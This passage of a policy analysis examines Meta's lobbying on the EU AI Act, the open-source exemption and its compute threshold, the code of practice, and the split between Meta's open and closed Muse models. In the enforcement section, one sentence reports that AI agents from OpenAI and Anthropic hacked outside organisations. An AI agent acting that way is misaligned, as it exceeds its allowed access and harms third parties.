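The licence is therefore irrelevant to the largest model, unless Meta can persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. Meta could argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models, a standard the Commission expects to change as capabilities increase. This might well be a good argument for a model from July 2024, which Meta has until August 2027 to bring into compliance. But Meta would have to prove it, and making the argument would not suspend its obligations. The Commission will not accept the argument that a highly capable model is safe because its developer has added safeguards.

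Whether the two smaller models qualify for the exemption depends on their licence. If they did, Meta would mainly have less documentation to produce. It would also not have to appoint an EU representative, but that would matter little because it already licenses Llama to Europeans through an Irish subsidiary.

Llama 4 is harder to assess because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to *The Llama 4 Herd*, Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion. If only active parameters count, Meta would have had to train Maverick on about 98 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than six times as many as it used for Llama 3.1. Both released models are therefore probably below the threshold.

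Meta also previewed a larger model, Behemoth, as a "teacher" for training smaller ones through a technique called distillation. Under the guidelines, the computing used to train a teacher does not count towards the smaller model's total, but the computing used to generate unpublished training data does. A developer can therefore keep its largest model private and publish smaller models distilled from it that stay below the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta later distilled its open Glimmer models from a proprietary system.

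### Who shaped the code of practice

The code of practice was meant to be the easiest way for Meta to comply with any duties the exemption did not remove. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting it in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment.

The companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl from spring 2025, found 15 US companies, including Meta, on the reported list of invitees. Civil society groups could not attend, and sources told the investigators that the promised minutes never reached them. In the general meetings, these groups had to submit questions beforehand and could not speak freely or write comments. They got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when officials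 told them that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission denied any "structural favouring", and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that participants "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only some of them could attend. There was a reasonable case for consulting developers separately, since they know best which tests are practical, but that does not explain why the other participants could not have the minutes. Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its pace and technical demands a barrier.

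Meta was also a corporate member of CEPS, a Brussels think tank and one of the contractors that helped the AI Office run the process. CEPS's corporate members, which include the other large tech companies, pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year. This is fairly weak evidence of influence. Insiders said the contractors' work was organising meetings and summarising comments, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest.

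Meta's own demands are less well documented than in 2023. In a confidential paper from early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that "poses a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". The passages that Corporate Europe Observatory published contain no proposed wording, unlike the 134-page document that Meta sent to governments two years earlier.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's top lobbyist also said that the company would not sign the code unless the text changed significantly. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write instead, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that Meta announced in February that it would not sign. In both accounts, Meta took its position months before the text was final.

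The influence of Google and Microsoft was clearer in the third draft, which appeared in March 2025. Both had asked, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that developers must assess to a list of optional ones, and the drafters did so. The two companies also opposed detailed copyright checks on datasets from third parties, arguing that these would reverse the burden of proof. Under the third draft, developers had only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about such datasets. The drafters also replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

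The matching papers show that Google and Microsoft coordinated their requests. They are weaker evidence of why the drafters agreed, since other participants may have argued for the same changes. Meta also stood to gain from the copyright changes, and BusinessEurope, of which it is a member, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. But no published part of Meta's paper matches a particular change in the draft.

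ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that Benifei and other MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that the drafts of the code weakened the Act. The US government pushed the Commission in the opposite direction, and in April its mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the code. In June, Nemitz, a former senior Commission official, and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies exclusive access to the latest text. They did not name the companies, so it is unclear from their account whether Meta was among them.

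### The refusal and its consequences

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the original deadline (Jackson 2025, *Europe's New AI Rulebook*). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. On 18 July Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign it.

Kaplan objected mainly that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also predicted that it would "throttle" the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them. He did not say which measures went too far, so the claim is difficult to test. A code that turns general duties into working procedures will always contain details that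 the law does not, and companies can still comply in another way.

The copyright chapter may have been a particular problem for Meta. The code bars companies from training on pirated material, according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*, and Corporate Europe Observatory notes that Meta used LibGen, a database of pirated books, to train Llama 3. But Kaplan did not mention copyright, and Meta could have opted out of that chapter alone. He did not mention open source either, although the Commission's guidelines, published the same day, made it much harder for Meta to claim the exemption.

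Most of Meta's main competitors signed. OpenAI had announced that it would sign a week before Meta's refusal, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed, while Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Google signed too, although it shared some of Meta's objections. Its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* said that the code's final version was better than the first, but that the Act and the code still risked slowing AI in Europe.

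The Act still binds Meta, which now has to explain to the AI Office how its own measures meet the law. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares a company's measures with those in the code, so Meta may still end up using the code as a benchmark. Meta can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. Signatories that keep their commitments may receive lower fines.

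Refusing to sign carried little immediate risk for Meta, because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that American courts might later treat a refusal to follow the code as negligence, but they cite no case where this has happened. A more concrete risk for Meta is that the Commission can approve the code through an implementing act, which would give the code general validity throughout the EU. Nemitz and Oueslati expect that regulators would then use it as the official test of compliance for every provider, including non-signatories.

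## August 2025 to December 2026: higher spending, a reopened law and closed models

Meta still spends more on lobbying the EU than any other company. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a ranking based on register entries from May 2026, puts Meta's declared costs at €10 million or more a year. Among other technology companies, Amazon declares €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Meta also came first in an October 2025 study that put the tech sector's total spending at €151 million a year (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*).

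Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which produced both studies, campaign against corporate lobbying. For the 2026 ranking they left out 16 entries that looked implausibly high.

### How the studies arrive at their totals

To add up declared ranges, the groups have to pick a number within each one, and they appear to use the lower end. The ranking gives round figures for Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, whereas the midpoints of ranges €1 million wide, like Meta's for 2023, would end in half a million. The totals are therefore probably a little too low.

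Meta's figure is the least precise, because "€10 million+" has no upper limit. LobbyControl calculates that Meta's costs have risen by €5.75 million, or 135%, since 2020, from an implied €4.25 million, but the true increase could be larger. If Meta spent another €2 million next year, the ranking would not show it.

Kroet reports that Meta's lobbying costs rose by €2 million in two years, so the comparison must have started from €8 million. But Meta declared between €9 million and €10 million for the 2023 financial year, so the rise since then may be very small. The €8 million is probably an older figure, because the earlier study was published in 2023 and companies declare a year's costs only after the year has ended. On the studies' own numbers, Meta's costs grew by 25% in those two years and the sector's by about a third, so Meta was not unusual in spending more.

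The 2026 ranking gives a total of €73 million for technology, but it covers only the 23 tech companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each, so the lower total does not mean that spending has halved.

### Meetings with MEPs

Meta's recorded meetings with far-right MEPs rose from one in the whole of the previous parliamentary term to 38 in the current one by January 2026, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026). Four of the MEPs met Meta in a single week in December 2025, and the Digital Omnibus came up in most of those meetings.

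Some of the jump from one to 38 must come from the new reporting rules, since most MEPs did not have to publish their meetings in the previous term. The right also has more seats now, so any company that wants a majority has more reason to talk to it. Even so, the December meetings are fairly good evidence that Meta was seeking these parties' votes for the omnibus, though they do not show which part of the package Meta discussed.

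### What the Digital Omnibus did to the AI Act

In October 2025 the Commission still said it did not plan to pause the AI Act, but a month later it proposed postponing part of it. Meta had pressed for such a change in Washington as well as in Brussels. According to LobbyControl, Joel Kaplan said at a security conference in Munich in February 2025 that Meta would ask Donald Trump for help whenever it felt that EU rules discriminated against it.

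Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with published lobbying papers. They discuss three changes to the AI Act:

| Proposed change | Who had asked for something similar | Link to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the rules for high-risk systems | The trade associations DigitalEurope and CCIA; Meta | Meta's own words, but it wanted much more |
| End the public registration of systems that a company itself judges not to be high-risk | DigitalEurope and another association, Dot Europe | Through membership of DigitalEurope |
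| Let more developers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias | Google and the trade association ITI | No request by Meta quoted |

Even Meta's request for a pause only loosely matched the Commission's proposal. Meta called it "critical to first pause the implementation and enforcement" of the Act, so that the EU could then reform it, but the Commission proposed to delay only some of the rules. DigitalEurope's request was much closer to the proposal, because it asked for a delay to the high-risk requirements until at least 12 months after the relevant technical standards came out. Many others, including the Trump administration, were also pushing for a delay.

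The Commission gave businesses far more access than their critics while it prepared the package. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 attendees at the Commission's five "reality check" workshops. The count is stronger evidence of the industry's access in general than of Meta's.

The amendments that became law in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules but left the open-source exemption and the rules for general-purpose models unchanged. So Meta did not get a pause in the rules that apply to it as a model developer. None of the requests that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote mentions open-source models.

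The amendments also ban AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

In a paper for Ireland's presidency of the Council, which began in July 2026, Meta wrote that the omnibus "falls significantly short" and called for a "complete overhaul of Europe's digital rulebook". The complaint is consistent with the EU having adopted a delay rather than the pause Meta wanted, though a company may also complain about a law that favours it in the hope of getting a better one.

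### The data rules and Parliament's rapporteur

The other half of the omnibus, on data protection, probably mattered more to Meta. The Commission proposed to amend the GDPR so that developers could rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data without asking for consent. People could still opt out. The same issue had stopped Meta from training on Facebook and Instagram posts in 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that nearly every company and trade association had lobbied for the change, although the papers they quote come from CCIA, DigitalEurope and Dot Europe. The Commission described its changes to the GDPR as a "face-lift".

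In February 2026 Parliament's industry committee chose the Finnish MEP Aura Salla as its rapporteur for these data rules. Salla had been Meta's head of EU affairs from May 2020 to April 2023. Transparency International EU and six other groups wrote to the committee asking it to withdraw the appointment (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*). They said that Salla had lobbied on EU privacy rules for Meta, met the company in September 2024 and January 2025, and failed to list her old job as a potential conflict of interest when she became rapporteur.

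The last of these complaints is the most serious, because Parliament's code of conduct requires MEPs to declare such conflicts. The two meetings prove little by themselves, because a rapporteur on data rules would be expected to meet a company of Meta's size, and both took place more than a year before the appointment. The letter does not allege that Meta had any part in the committee's choice.

The case also has almost nothing to do with open-source models. Salla's file covered the GDPR and the rules on cookies, not the amendments to the AI Act, and Salla left Meta five months before the company sent governments its proposed wording for the exemption.

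### From Llama to Muse

While Meta was lobbying on the omnibus, it stopped releasing its best models openly. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its first new AI model in a year, and kept the weights to itself. *Life After Llama*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, described this as a pivot away from the Llama strategy. Meta then published some models and withheld others:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | Could the exemption apply? |
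|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed | No |
| Glimmer | August | Open, under the Apache 2.0 licence | Probably |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Undecided at launch | Not while the weights are closed |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed | No |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open, under Meta's own licence | Probably not |

Glimmer has the best case for the exemption. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, without the Llama licence's user thresholds or regional exclusions. Glimmer is also small. Even if it uses all 30 billion of its parameters for every token, Meta would have needed about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, more than three times as many as for Llama 3.1. Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, so the computing used to generate any unpublished training data would also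 count, but only a very large amount would bring the total to 10^25. Meta would also have to avoid monetising the model in ways the Commission's guidelines rule out.

Muse Spark Open is much larger. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives 816 billion parameters, of which the model uses 42 billion for each token. Meta does not state how much computing went into training. With the Commission's formula, and counting only the active parameters, the model would reach the threshold at:

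10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.2 × 10^10) ≈ 4.0 × 10^13 tokens

This is 40 trillion tokens, about two and a half times as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on. A company with Meta's resources could easily have used that many for a model that also handles images, audio and video, so Muse Spark Open may well be above the threshold. If it is below, the Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

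The licence is the more obvious obstacle. The Act requires a licence open to anyone, but Meta describes "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". "Many developers" suggests that some must pay or ask permission. Fernandez (2026), in *Muse Spark Open*, objects that the Open Source Initiative does not recognise the licence. This argument is weaker because the Act has its own test and does not refer to the initiative's list.

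The closed models can't use the exemption, whether or not they pose systemic risk.

### Does the exemption explain the split?

On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models". *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) described the AI Act's exemption as built around this split between weaker open models and stronger closed ones. A subheading in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) said the new model would "take advantage of exemptions in the European AI Act".

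Constantin has a point about the incentives. The Act exempts weaker open models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Muse Wonder is probably in the systemic-risk class, since Meta places it at the frontier. If so, publishing its weights would not remove any of Meta's duties under the Act and could make some harder to carry out.

But this doesn't show that Meta closed its best models because of the Act. In July 2024, after the EU adopted the law, Meta published the largest version of Llama 3.1, which was trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of computing power. The Act's duties did not yet apply, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, Meta showed with Llama 4 that it can withhold a model from Europeans alone when European rules are the problem, whereas it has closed Muse Wonder to developers everywhere.

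Kitson's claim is probably wrong. Meta had released Glimmer under Apache 2.0 only two months earlier and could have done the same with Muse Spark Open if it had wanted the exemption, but it chose a more restrictive licence. Perhaps Meta knew that the model was above the threshold and that no licence would exempt it, but then it could not have been taking advantage of the exemption.

The timing of the release also has a more ordinary explanation. Muse Spark Open consists of the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows, and Meta had already planned to publish these at the beginning of September (Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). However, when Meta launched Muse Wonder three days before the release, it had still not said whether it would open that model (Constantin (2026), in *Meta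 says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

Wang cited safety and capabilities as his reasons for keeping the strongest models closed, and neither concerns European law. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks. Wang also said that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American, which explains why Meta still publishes some.

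Constantin contrasts Wang's statement with one from five weeks earlier, in which Mark Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two statements are compatible if Zuckerberg meant companies that keep a model from the public altogether, since Meta did launch Muse Wonder as a closed product. They are harder to reconcile with Meta's older argument that open development makes AI safe.

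Money is at least as plausible a motive as safety, though Meta did not give it as a reason. Fortune pointed out that Llama had given Meta influence among developers, while its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

Meta also kept asking for looser rules when it released a model openly. At Glimmer's launch, it complained that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones (Wilson, 2026, *Meta pushes for looser AI rules as it launches smaller, customizable model*). The exemption would do little to address that complaint in Europe, because it does not waive the duties on copyright and training data.

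### Enforcement since August 2026

Unlike the older Llama models, the Muse models have no grace period, so Meta must meet the applicable duties as soon as it puts one on the EU market.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

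Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies. Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral whether they were among them, and none answered immediately. It is unclear whether Meta received a request in August. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers with which it was already in close contact. A company that fails to answer gets a second request and then risks a fine.

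In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Meta was not involved in those incidents. A headline that month about draft rules for fines did mention Meta, but the draft sets out general procedure and is not a case against the company. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

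A complaint could also bring the dispute over Meta's licences to the AI Office, which has opened a channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report its provider. If Meta claimed the exemption for Muse Spark Open and withheld the technical information it would normally owe such companies, one of them could complain, and the office might then have to decide whether the licence qualifies.
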